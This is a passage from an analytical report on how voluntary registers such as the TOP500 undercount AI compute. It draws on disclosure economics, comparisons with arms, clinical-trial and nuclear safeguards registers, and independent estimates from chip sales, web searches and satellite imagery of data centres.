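Large AI companies do appear on the TOP500, although critics sometimes claim they never do. Microsoft's Eagle, a 2023 cluster of H100 chips, ranked fourth in late 2024 and now ranks seventh. The June 2026 data in Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) also include two clusters run by cloud companies, Nebius's ISEG2 in Amsterdam in 15th place and Core42's Maximus-02 in Buffalo, New York, in 18th. Both use Nvidia's H200 AI chips. Balci also lists Nvidia, SoftBank and the translation company DeepL, among others. Most of the anonymous entries in 2018 also belonged to cloud and hosting companies.

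The largest AI clusters are missing. The top twenty of June 2026 contain no machine from xAI, Amazon, Google or Meta, and Reuters reports that most of the big cloud companies choose not to compete. Yet these companies are not especially secretive about their hardware. By late 2024 the public knew that xAI had set up its first Colossus, with 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, as John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* recounts. Epoch AI's top five includes Amazon and Meta sites but no Google site, so Google's fleet is harder to compare with a ranking of single machines.

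Companies rarely explain why they don't submit. John D. Cook suggests that a ranking may not be a priority, or that a machine's network or stability may be too poor for a good result.

The benchmark run probably takes too little machine time to deter companies. Meuer and colleagues publish the number of equations solved for each entry, and dividing the work this implies by the machine's speed gives the duration. Eagle solved 11.8 million equations at 561.2 petaflop/s, which takes about 32 minutes. LineShine solved 37.6 million in four and a half hours. Preparation and failed attempts can take far longer, but a company that trains models for months could spare the time if it wanted the result. Public laboratories have better reasons to want it. The New York Times notes that fast machines in China and Japan have regularly spurred American agencies to push for more supercomputing money. xAI,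 by contrast, got its publicity from the number of chips it had.

Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if hyperscalers submitted their systems. Nobody can check this directly, but the existing entries allow a rough test, and its result depends on the numerical precision used.

At least one commercial cluster would very probably have taken first place in 64-bit arithmetic. Eagle's 14,400 chips reached 39 trillion FLOP/s each in the HPL run. At that rate, a cluster needs about 56,000 H100s to equal LineShine's 2.2 exaflop/s, and the first 100,000 chips of Colossus would have reached 3.9 exaflop/s. Larger machines may get less out of each chip. Maximus-02 reached only 45 percent of its theoretical peak, compared with Eagle's 66 percent. But John D. Cook puts the peak of Colossus at 6 exaflop/s, and 45 percent of that is 2.7 exaflop/s, still more than LineShine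 reached.

Four more are less certain. Newer AI chips get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, so an H100-equivalent can have much less 64-bit speed than a real H100. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the smallest of Epoch AI's top five, has 769,000 H100-equivalents. To match LineShine, it would need a measured 64-bit speed of 2.9 trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, or 7 percent of what Eagle got from each H100. Chips with modest 64-bit hardware would reach that easily, but a site whose chips had almost none would fail however large it was. A site without a fast network between its buildings could not run HPL as one machine. Goodrich's estimate is therefore plausible but unproven on HPL.

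At the precisions used in AI there is little room for doubt.

| Machine | 64-bit speed, exaflop/s | 16-bit peak, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.2 (measured) | 11 |
| Eagle | 0.56 (measured) | 14 |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | 3.9 (estimate) | 100 |

Dongarra gives LineShine a 16-bit peak of 11 exaflop/s. An H100 does about a thousandth of an exaflop/s at 16 bits, so LineShine equals about 11,000 H100s. Eagle, in seventh place, has more than that, which makes it the more powerful machine for AI, at least on paper. LineShine's peak for 8-bit integers is 40 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would equal about 20,000 H100s if an H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits. (Lockwood writes that LineShine has no 8-bit support, perhaps thinking of 8-bit floating-point numbers.) Even on this more generous count, Fairwater Atlanta has 38 times as much compute as LineShine and the other four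 sites have more, so Goodrich is right about AI.

Eagle's entry also shows how little a company can disclose and still take part. It does not give the system's town or power consumption, while the entry for Germany's JUPITER Booster gives both. A reader of the TOP500 also could not tell that Microsoft owned anything larger.

### Secret government systems

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the United States, was on the first edition of the public TOP500 list in June 1993. TOP500's *National Security Agency* shows two of its machines in that edition. The faster one, in fourth place, was a Thinking Machines CM-5 with 512 processors and a measured speed of 30.4 billion FLOP/s. The record leaves the city blank and gives the field of use as "Classified". The agency had six machines on the list from June 1994 to June 1995. Its last entry, a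 single machine in 491st place, dates from June 1998.

The CM-5 also shows that the reason for a machine's disappearance from the list can be unclear. Its speed stayed the same while its rank fell from fourth to ninth in November 1994 and to 83rd in June 1997. By November 1997 the agency's highest-ranked machine was in 317th place, so the CM-5 was no longer listed. It could hardly have dropped from 83rd place to below 500th in five months, so somebody must have removed it. Perhaps the agency had switched it off or no longer wanted it listed. By contrast, the last NSA machine was so near the bottom in June 1998 that faster new systems alone could have pushed it off the list.

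By then the list included much faster secret machines, without an agency's name. In the June 1998 edition, second and third place went to two American computers whose owner is given only as "Government" and whose use is "Classified". Together they reached 1.53 trillion FLOP/s, more than the 1.34 trillion of the leader, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories. The entries don't show whether they belonged to the NSA or another agency. A government can thus let a register count a machine and still conceal who uses it, where it is and what it is for.

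Nuclear weapons laboratories disclose much more about their hardware, though they keep the programs they run and the results secret. *85 U.S. federal supercomputers among world's top 500* (Daukantas, 2001) reports that in June 2001 the American government owned eight of the ten fastest listed machines, and that four of the ten belonged to the Energy Department's programme for simulating nuclear weapons. The government now uses El Capitan to develop and maintain the nuclear stockpile, yet the machine's entry gives the laboratory, the town, the processors, the number of cores and a power draw of 29.7 megawatts. Tuolumne, a smaller machine of the same design at the same laboratory, is in 14th place.

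The difference probably comes from what each institution gains by being listed. A weapons laboratory competes for public money and can use a high rank to show that its simulations run on the best equipment available. A code-breaking agency gains nothing comparable, and disclosing the exact speed of its computers might help an adversary judge which codes the agency can break. This is an inference, since neither kind of institution has published its reasons.

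The NSA's public record on the TOP500 ends in 1998. The list doesn't show how many machines the agency has had since, how fast they are or whether any were entered under another name, and it can't be used to set an upper limit on their number or speed. It also can't show what other countries' agencies own. Even when a register lists a machine correctly, it could miss a secret user, because an agency could rent capacity in a commercial data centre on hardware registered under the company's name.

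## When owners choose to disclose: theory and the experience of other registers

The owners who stayed off the TOP500 had different reasons, but economists would say that each compared what it would gain if outsiders knew its capacity with what it would lose by disclosing it. Two papers from 1981 prove that nobody stays silent when disclosure is free and outsiders can check it. Later models relax those conditions and produce gaps much like those in the TOP500.

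### Why silence should unravel

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the idea with a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

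The same reasoning applies to computers. Suppose that a hundred owners have capacities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each benefits more, for instance through customers or funding, the more capacity outsiders think it has. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume that everyone has the average capacity, 50. Every owner above 50 then does better by disclosing. The average among the remaining owners is 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too. The average then falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only an owner with no capacity has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students who decide whether to reveal their grades.

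Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may hold back any of them. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever the data are, his report must leave the buyer with a belief at least as favourable as the truth. A rational buyer's beliefs are also correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high. The buyer therefore ends up as well informed as under full disclosure.

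Grossman limits the argument to statements that cost almost nothing to make and to check, such as the number of oranges in a box, as opposed to a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can verify. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." That is a very strong assumption for computing, because a company can prove that it has a cluster by running a test on it but has no comparable way to prove that it does not have another one.

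Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A reader who applied this rule to the TOP500 would badly underestimate Microsoft's unlisted systems, because Microsoft submitted Eagle but not its far larger Fairwater site.

Real people are also less suspicious than the buyers in these papers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a game in which senders could reveal or withhold a piece of information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of a compute register rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent owner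 had.

### Disclosure costs and owners with nothing to show

The simplest way to stop the unravelling is to charge for disclosure. In a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, every firm that discloses pays the same fixed cost, for example for an auditor. An owner with capacity T is indifferent between the two options if

T − cost = average capacity of the silent owners.

When capacities are spread evenly from 0, owners below the disclosure threshold T have an average capacity of T/2, so T is twice the cost of disclosing. If disclosure costs 20, owners below 40 stay silent and the rest disclose. If owners behaved this way, a register would omit small systems and include all the large ones, which is roughly what governments would want. A fixed cost, such as the work of preparing a benchmark run, therefore can't explain why the largest AI clusters are missing from the TOP500.

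Another obstacle arises when some people stay silent for innocent reasons. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In Smith's account of the model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Investors can't tell them from managers with bad news, so those with bad news also stay silent, and their firms' shares sell for more than they would if the news were known.

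For computing, the innocent group would be owners who have never run the benchmark or do not care about rankings. Suppose that they make up a quarter of all owners and have the same mix of capacities as the rest, so their average is 50% of the maximum. Other owners also stay silent if their capacity is below a third of the maximum, which is the average for the silent group as a whole. The register then contains half of all systems and three-quarters of the largest, since large owners who care about their reputation still want their systems listed.

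The problem is worse when outsiders don't know that the owner exists. Grossman's buyer can see that the box in front of him has no label, but someone reading a register can't notice that a cluster is missing if they don't know about it. The missing cluster arouses no suspicion, so its owner loses nothing by staying silent.

### When only large systems are costly to disclose

Smith mentions a common criticism of the fixed-cost model, that the cost should depend on what the firm discloses. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model addresses this criticism by including an opponent, such as a competitor, who harms the firm if he believes its value exceeds some threshold. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) describes the possible results, including one in which firms with low values and firms with values above the threshold stay silent, while those in between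 disclose.

This applies when a government imposes sanctions on the owners of very large computers. Suppose that, among the same hundred owners, any who disclose a system above 80 lose 60 through sanctions or lost secrecy, while the others lose nothing by disclosing.

Suppose that the silent owners are those below some capacity t and the 20 above 80. The t small owners have an average capacity of t/2, or t²/2 in total. The 20 large ones have an average of 90, or 1,800 in total. Outsiders who can't tell them apart credit each silent owner with

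(t²/2 + 1,800) ÷ (t + 20).

An owner with exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns t, and staying silent, which earns this average. Setting the two equal gives t² + 40t − 3,600 = 0, and the positive solution is t = √4,000 − 20, or about 43.2. The large owners also prefer silence, because even the largest, with 100, would lose 60 by disclosing and keep only 40, less than the 43.2 it gets by staying silent.

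Owners with capacity between 43 and 80 register. They have 37 percent of the systems and 45 percent of the capacity, but no system above 80 is on the register. Small and large owners benefit from each other's silence. An owner with 10 is credited with 43 because some silent owners have 90, and the owner with 90 avoids sanctions because most silent owners are small. If inspectors had a list of the silent owners and visited them at random, about one visit in three would lead to a system above 80.

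| Assumption | Silent owners | Systems listed | Capacity listed | Systems above 80 listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and checkable | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every disclosure costs 20 | those below 40 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| A quarter of owners have nothing to show | that quarter, and others below 33 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Disclosing a system above 80 costs 60 | those below 43 and above 80 | 37% | 45% | 0% |

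The last result depends more on which owners bear the cost than on its exact size, as long as it is high enough. A cost that falls on everyone keeps small systems off the list, while a cost that starts at a threshold keeps large ones off. At any cost above 57, the 20 large owners can all stay silent, and disclosure by the small owners stops at 43. At a cost of 56, however, the largest owners prefer to disclose despite it. This lowers the average of the silent group, so more owners disclose until the register is full.

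No real sanctions regime would produce such a sharp jump, but the example suggests that a register's organisers might only have to reduce the drawbacks of disclosure until the largest owners wanted public credit more than the protection of secrecy. Keeping entries confidential would reduce those drawbacks, but it would also take away the credit that makes owners register.

The figure of 43 is not the only possible outcome, because the result depends on what outsiders first believe about silent owners. Suijs reports that full disclosure is always an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model, and it is one here at a cost of 60. If outsiders treat silence as proof of zero capacity, an owner with 80 would rather disclose and keep 20 than get nothing. If outsiders first credit silent owners with 50, the average for the whole group, the figure settles at 43 within a couple of rounds. If they start below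 about 26, all owners end up disclosing. A new register starts with nobody on it, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that its readers will be too trusting, so 43 is the more likely result.

Suijs then combines the threat from the opponent with a small fixed cost for every disclosure, and together they can leave the register empty. On the scale used here, there is an equilibrium in which no owner discloses if each disclosure costs 10, the opponent acts at a threshold between 50 and 60, and his action costs at least 40, although neither cost alone would produce it.

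Two other assumptions make the example too favourable. It spreads capacity evenly, but a few owners hold most of the world's AI compute. If the top fifth of systems had four-fifths of the capacity and their owners all stayed silent, the register could contain at most a fifth of the total. The example also assumes that outsiders know how many owners are silent and how capacity is distributed. Without that knowledge, they could not work out the figure of 43 or even notice that the largest systems were missing.

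The assumption that large owners have something to fear fits Chinese supercomputing centres better than American AI companies, which often publicise their largest sites. Smith's discussion of competition helps explain the difference. Firms tend to disclose good news that deters rivals, such as their own technical progress, and to withhold good news that would attract them. A company that announces a giant cluster may hope to discourage competitors or impress investors. It can do that with a press release, so it gains little more from a TOP500 listing, and its absence from the list is almost no evidence of whether it is hiding anything.

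### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Governments have run a voluntary register of arms transfers, the UN Register of Conventional Arms, for more than thirty years. The General Assembly set it up in 1991 to build trust between states. Each year the UN asks members to report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons, as well as small arms. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says that 175 states, about nine in ten members, have reported at least once.

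Participation in any one year is much lower. More than 100 states reported annually in the early 2000s. According to UNODA's yearbook, 74 reported in 2023 and only 65, a third of UN members, in 2024. Reports to another voluntary UN scheme, on military spending, fell from 63 to 57 over the same period. A compute register could decline in the same way if owners join when it is new and attracts attention, then stop updating their entries once staff move on or nobody reads them.

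Even so, UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 percent of the volume of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. This is the opposite of the worked example, since few states participate but the Register covers the largest exporters well. UNODA does not show how it calculated the estimate, and checking it would require a figure for the total trade from outside the Register.

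One likely reason for the good coverage is that each transfer has two parties. If the exporter reports a sale of 50 tanks, the importer conceals little by staying silent, and an importer who knows this has less reason to do so. A register of AI chips could also ask both makers and buyers, but this method would not work for a register of clusters, since a cluster usually has one owner and nobody else has to mention it.

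A major participant can still withdraw for political reasons. China stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in the late 1990s, and did not resume until 2007, because the United States had included arms sales to Taiwan in its own reports. China's objection had nothing to do with revealing its own weapons. A compute register is likely to face similar disputes, for instance over which country a data centre in a disputed territory or a company's overseas cluster belongs to.

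The UN Register also addresses the problem in Dye's model by letting a state that bought and sold nothing file a "nil report", which distinguishes it from a state that stays silent because it has something to hide. Companies could likewise declare that they own no cluster above a given size. They could still lie, but a false statement is easier to punish than an omission from a voluntary list.

The comparison with compute fails in several ways. UN membership is public, so anyone can list the states that did not report, but no such list exists for cluster owners. The Register also mainly covers transfers, and states may choose whether to report what they hold or build for themselves. A compute register on that model would miss chips that a company designs for its own use, such as Google's. Annual reporting is also too slow for AI. Reports on one calendar year are due on 31 May of the next,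 so a transfer in early January can take almost 17 months to appear. At the recent growth rate, the record size for an AI data centre would increase more than fivefold in that time.

A legal duty to report helps, but it still leaves large gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to report their arms exports and imports every year, though the treaty text, reproduced in the Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, lets them leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. The ATT Monitor, a project that tracks the treaty, reports that 70 members had submitted their reports on transfers in 2025, about 60 percent of the 116 states that belonged to the treaty at the end of 2024. This share is higher than in the voluntary Register, but states that join such a treaty are probably more willing to report anyway. The ATT Monitor judged that only 23 percent of members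 filed a report detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent.

### Clinical trials and the power of journals

Drug companies once had an obvious reason to publish only the trials in which a drug worked, and doctors who read the journals could not tell how many other trials were missing. The United States opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many sponsors did not use it.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members edited several leading journals, announced that those journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. For trials that began after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register before they enrolled the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose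 from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73 percent.

The editors had no legal power over sponsors, but in terms of the disclosure models, they made silence worse for sponsors than disclosure. They also had sponsors register trials before the first patient enrolled, when sponsors did not yet know whether the results would be good or bad and so could not register only the successes.

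Registration did not guarantee useful entries. Companies left the field for the main outcome blank for 24 percent of the 2,670 studies they added between the two dates, according to Zarin and colleagues. Journals also did not fully enforce their rule. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked up 323 published trials in the registers. They found no registration for 28 percent of them, and only 46 percent had been registered with a clear main outcome before the trial ended. The published papers gave them an independent list of trials to check against the registers, but the TOP500 has no comparable second list.

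In 2007 Congress also required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Sponsors who failed to do so risked fines of up to $10,000 a day. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent in all by the time of the count, when the government had not fined anyone.

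Registering a trial takes a few hours, while reporting results takes much more work and may embarrass the sponsor. The editors also carried out their threat at least some of the time, and the government did not. The comparison therefore does not show that journals are stronger than governments. The more useful lesson is that early registration makes it possible to identify missing reports. DeVito and colleagues could calculate a compliance rate because the trials were already on the register. If owners made a short entry for each data centre when construction starts, officials would have a similar list of who should report more fully later.

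Finding an equivalent of the journals for AI compute is harder. Medical researchers need publication for their careers, and companies need it to persuade doctors. An AI company can train and sell a model without a journal's approval or a place on the TOP500 list. The nearest equivalents are organizations that control something a large cluster needs, such as chips, electricity, insurance or government contracts. They would have to act together, because an owner turned away by one chip supplier could go to another. Such a condition would also miss owners that do not seek any of these things publicly, just as the editors' rule did not affect sponsors that never meant to publish.

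Early registration would also achieve less for AI compute than for clinical trials. A trial sponsor registers before it knows the result, but the buyer of 100,000 chips already knows roughly how powerful its cluster will be. An owner who expects sanctions for a large system therefore has as much reason to stay silent when construction begins as when it ends.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared nuclear material

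Checks that cover only the entries on a list can miss what was left off it, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check that the declared reactor fuel was still there, and they found it in place as late as November 1990. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

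After the Gulf War of 1991, a Security Council resolution let inspectors search Iraq far more widely. They uncovered a large effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method from the Second World War that most experts thought obsolete, as well as work on gas centrifuges. Iraq's declarations about its reactor fuel had been largely accurate, but it had not declared these programs. A compute register can have the same problem if its entries are correct but its coverage is poor.

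The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, and after Iraq it reorganised its work around completeness. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements with the agency. It extends their declarations beyond nuclear material to uranium mines, related research, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The agency also checks the declarations against satellite images, trade data and information from other governments for contradictions.

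The agency also words its conclusions to match what it could check. For states without the protocol, it normally concludes only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. For states with the protocol, it can conclude, after a broader evaluation, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The keepers of a compute register could do the same at no cost by stating whether they checked only the listed systems or also searched for unlisted ones.

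More than 130 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and a state with something to hide can refuse it. Other governments know that the state exists and has refused, so they can draw the same suspicious conclusion that Grossman's buyers draw from an unlabelled box. A company's absence from a compute register supports that conclusion only if someone already knows that the company has a cluster.

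Large AI data centres are hard to hide, which makes inspection easier than in the nuclear case, but other features of compute make it harder. AI chips are legal and common, whereas enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a swab from a server hall cannot show what the machines computed. An operator can also switch a cluster from a permitted job to a forbidden one without moving any hardware.

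The legal difference is even larger. Iraq had promised to declare everything, so each undeclared building was a breach that other states could act on. The owner of an unlisted cluster has broken no promise to the TOP500, and the organisers have no right to search for it.

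## What independent counts find missing

Researchers have estimated how much AI compute exists and who has it by reading press releases, adding up chip sales and buying satellite images, none of which requires an owner's permission. None of these methods has produced a complete list, and their totals differ in date and unit. Researchers can still use them to estimate the TOP500's share of the world's AI compute, which is probably no more than a few percent.

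### Searching the public record

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset of AI supercomputers mainly from the web. They searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive twelve-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and ran separate searches for individual countries. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which yielded about 2,500 possible machines that people then checked by hand. The team also drew on the TOP500, a dataset of notable AI models and a list of rental clusters, and two Chinese-speaking analysts looked for systems in China and Hong Kong. The TOP500 lists accelerator cores instead of chips, so the researchers divided by the number of cores per chip.

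The full dataset has 825 entries, but the analysis uses only 470. The researchers excluded 113 systems that were still only planned in March 2025, 92 possible duplicates, and some other entries. To estimate how much they had missed, they needed totals that didn't come from their own search.

| Outside total | Found in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6–13.1 million AI chips produced until 2025 | 1.2 million | 9–13% |
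| 2.09–2.47 million chips held by eight large companies | 0.34 million | 14–16% |
| 725 exaflop/s in China at 16 bits, end of 2024 | 146 exaflop/s | 20% |
| 25 largest known training runs | a possible machine for 12 | 48% |

The comparisons with chips and with China's total speed are the basis for the estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity. The outside totals are themselves rough. Public reports suggest that Nvidia had shipped 2.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, but one analyst's much higher figure for the last quarter would bring the total to about 4.5 million. The dataset contains 830,000 H100s and similar H200s, which is 33 percent of the lower total and 18 percent of the higher one. (The paper gives 37 and 20 percent, which doesn't quite match its own chip counts.)

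The figure for training runs is much higher but has the weakest support. For three of the twelve runs, the researchers know of the machine only because the developer described the run. For another three, the developer had a suitable machine, but nobody has confirmed that it was used for the run. Excluding these six runs leaves six of 25. The dataset has no machine for GPT-4o or any of the three Claude models among the 25.

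Coverage also varies greatly between companies. The dataset includes 43 percent of Meta's estimated H100s, 14 to 25 percent of Microsoft's, 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It has less than 4 percent of Google's own TPU chips. Pilz and colleagues explain that Nvidia and AMD publicise successful projects to attract customers, while Google used its TPUs internally and had little reason to describe more than a few large systems.

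Amazon's coverage depends on the definition of a cluster. In 2023 the company announced clusters of 20,000 H100s but didn't make clear whether the chips were on one campus. The researchers left these clusters out, so their company table includes none of Amazon's estimated 200,000 H100s. Elsewhere the paper gives Amazon's coverage as 10 percent, which matches the share that one such cluster would make up.

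Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so companies probably own more than the reported 80 percent of AI supercomputing. Suppose the dataset includes half of all public capacity but only 12 percent of private capacity. Every 80 units of private compute in the dataset would then represent 667 in the world, and every 20 units of public compute would represent 40, so the companies' true share would be 94 percent. This correction would not change the direction of the trend, but a government that used the published share to judge how much compute it controlled would overestimate the amount threefold.

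The researchers estimate that the dataset covers about the same share of AI compute in China as it does worldwide, but the individual entries for China are poorer. Official announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a computing speed without the numerical precision used to measure it. Some report one total for a zone with several campuses, and others count server racks. The dataset lists almost none of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China, although some may be in systems whose chip type is unknown.

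Pilz and colleagues also keep their method for finding Chinese machines private, because Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had been altered or replaced with malware. In the public version of the dataset, Epoch AI removes the names and links of Chinese systems and rounds their values to one significant figure. A machine with 14,900 chips is listed as having 10,000 and one with 15,100 as having 20,000, so an entry can be wrong by a third. Outsiders can use such data for national totals but cannot check individual entries the way Jones did when he found the duplicates in the TOP500. A voluntary register avoids this problem because the owner supplies the information and has no reason to delete the source.

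### Counting chips from sales

The makers of AI chips are few and mostly large, so researchers can also estimate chip numbers from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, using revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports. For example, revenue of $30 billion would mean a million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 1.2 million at $25,000. Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment figures, which provide a check. Epoch AI is least sure of Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

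Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the chips among companies. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, and financial analysts estimate how much comes from each. They attribute about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 to Microsoft. Data-centre products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's total, so Epoch AI attributes about 21 percent of data-centre revenue to Microsoft.

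Epoch AI also checks the result against what the buyers spend. If Meta had continued to account for 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, the proportion of Meta's investment that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, just as AI was driving that investment up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share of the revenue to about 13 percent. The correction is sensible, but it shows that the company figures depend partly on judgement.

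Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these data in *How to Catch a GPU* to argue that most of the world's AI hardware has a known owner. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent. The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

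The total of 20.2 million is also about a year old, because the ownership data behind Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* end in the last quarter of 2025. If the stock has since grown 2.5-fold, in line with quarterly additions, it would now be about 50 million. Not all delivered chips are running yet, either. Assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation, the newsletter estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025.

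In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The totals include chips that owners have since retired, though rapid growth makes these a small part of the stock. A sale can be counted when Nvidia delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, weeks or months before the final customer turns them on.

Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other buyers. Epoch AI infers the Chinese companies' holdings mainly from Huawei's chips and from chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules. It does not add smuggled chips to their total. Because the count starts from sales, a smuggled Nvidia chip is probably still in the world total, but under the wrong owner. The survey by Pilz and colleagues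 cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in a year. That is small relative to a world total of 20 million, but enough for a cluster as large as the first phase of Colossus.

Even when ownership data is correct, an official can't use it to work out where to send an inspector. A company with 3 million H100-equivalents could have them on three enormous campuses or in 300 buildings with 10,000 each. Epoch AI does not try to locate the chips covered by its ownership data, and it notes that American hyperscalers often build abroad. The owner also may not be the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

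Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound works only for unknown owners, because a well-known company or a government with large declared purchases could put some of its chips in an undisclosed building without changing the total. A million H100s is also a lot of compute, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak speed.

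### Looking for the buildings

Epoch AI also looks for the data centres themselves. Its public database launched in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15 percent. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The same listed sites would imply a world total 2.6 times as large at the low end of that interval as at the high end.

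Rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation help analysts tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image. Epoch AI's researchers knew from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

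To estimate a site's size, they count the cooling units. They calculate

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the 212 or so implied by the water flow listed in a permit for the building. In other cases with a reference figure, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the researchers had tuned the model partly on these same cases, so it may do worse on new ones. Equipment specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor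 of two.

The largest errors come from misreading the images. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Satellite images can't show which chips a data center contains, and a wrong guess changes the compute estimate even if the power estimate is right. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had the same hardware as Abilene would estimate 210,000 H100-equivalents, 2.6 times Epoch's figure.

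Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are for tracking compute. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that they can contribute little because the number and type of chips and the power consumption are hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. It examines a data centre of the Emirati company Khazna in Ajman and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies between what the companies had announced and what was visible on the ground. Its author therefore warns against relying only on official timelines, permits or company publications.

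The two positions are closer than they seem. An image is good evidence that a building exists and has cooling equipment by a certain date, but weak evidence of what the computers inside can do. Two sites are too few to estimate how often announcements are wrong. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used information from it, so the study is not an independent test of that database.

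### How small a site can researchers find?

The Federation's study focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten try to find where detection starts to fail.

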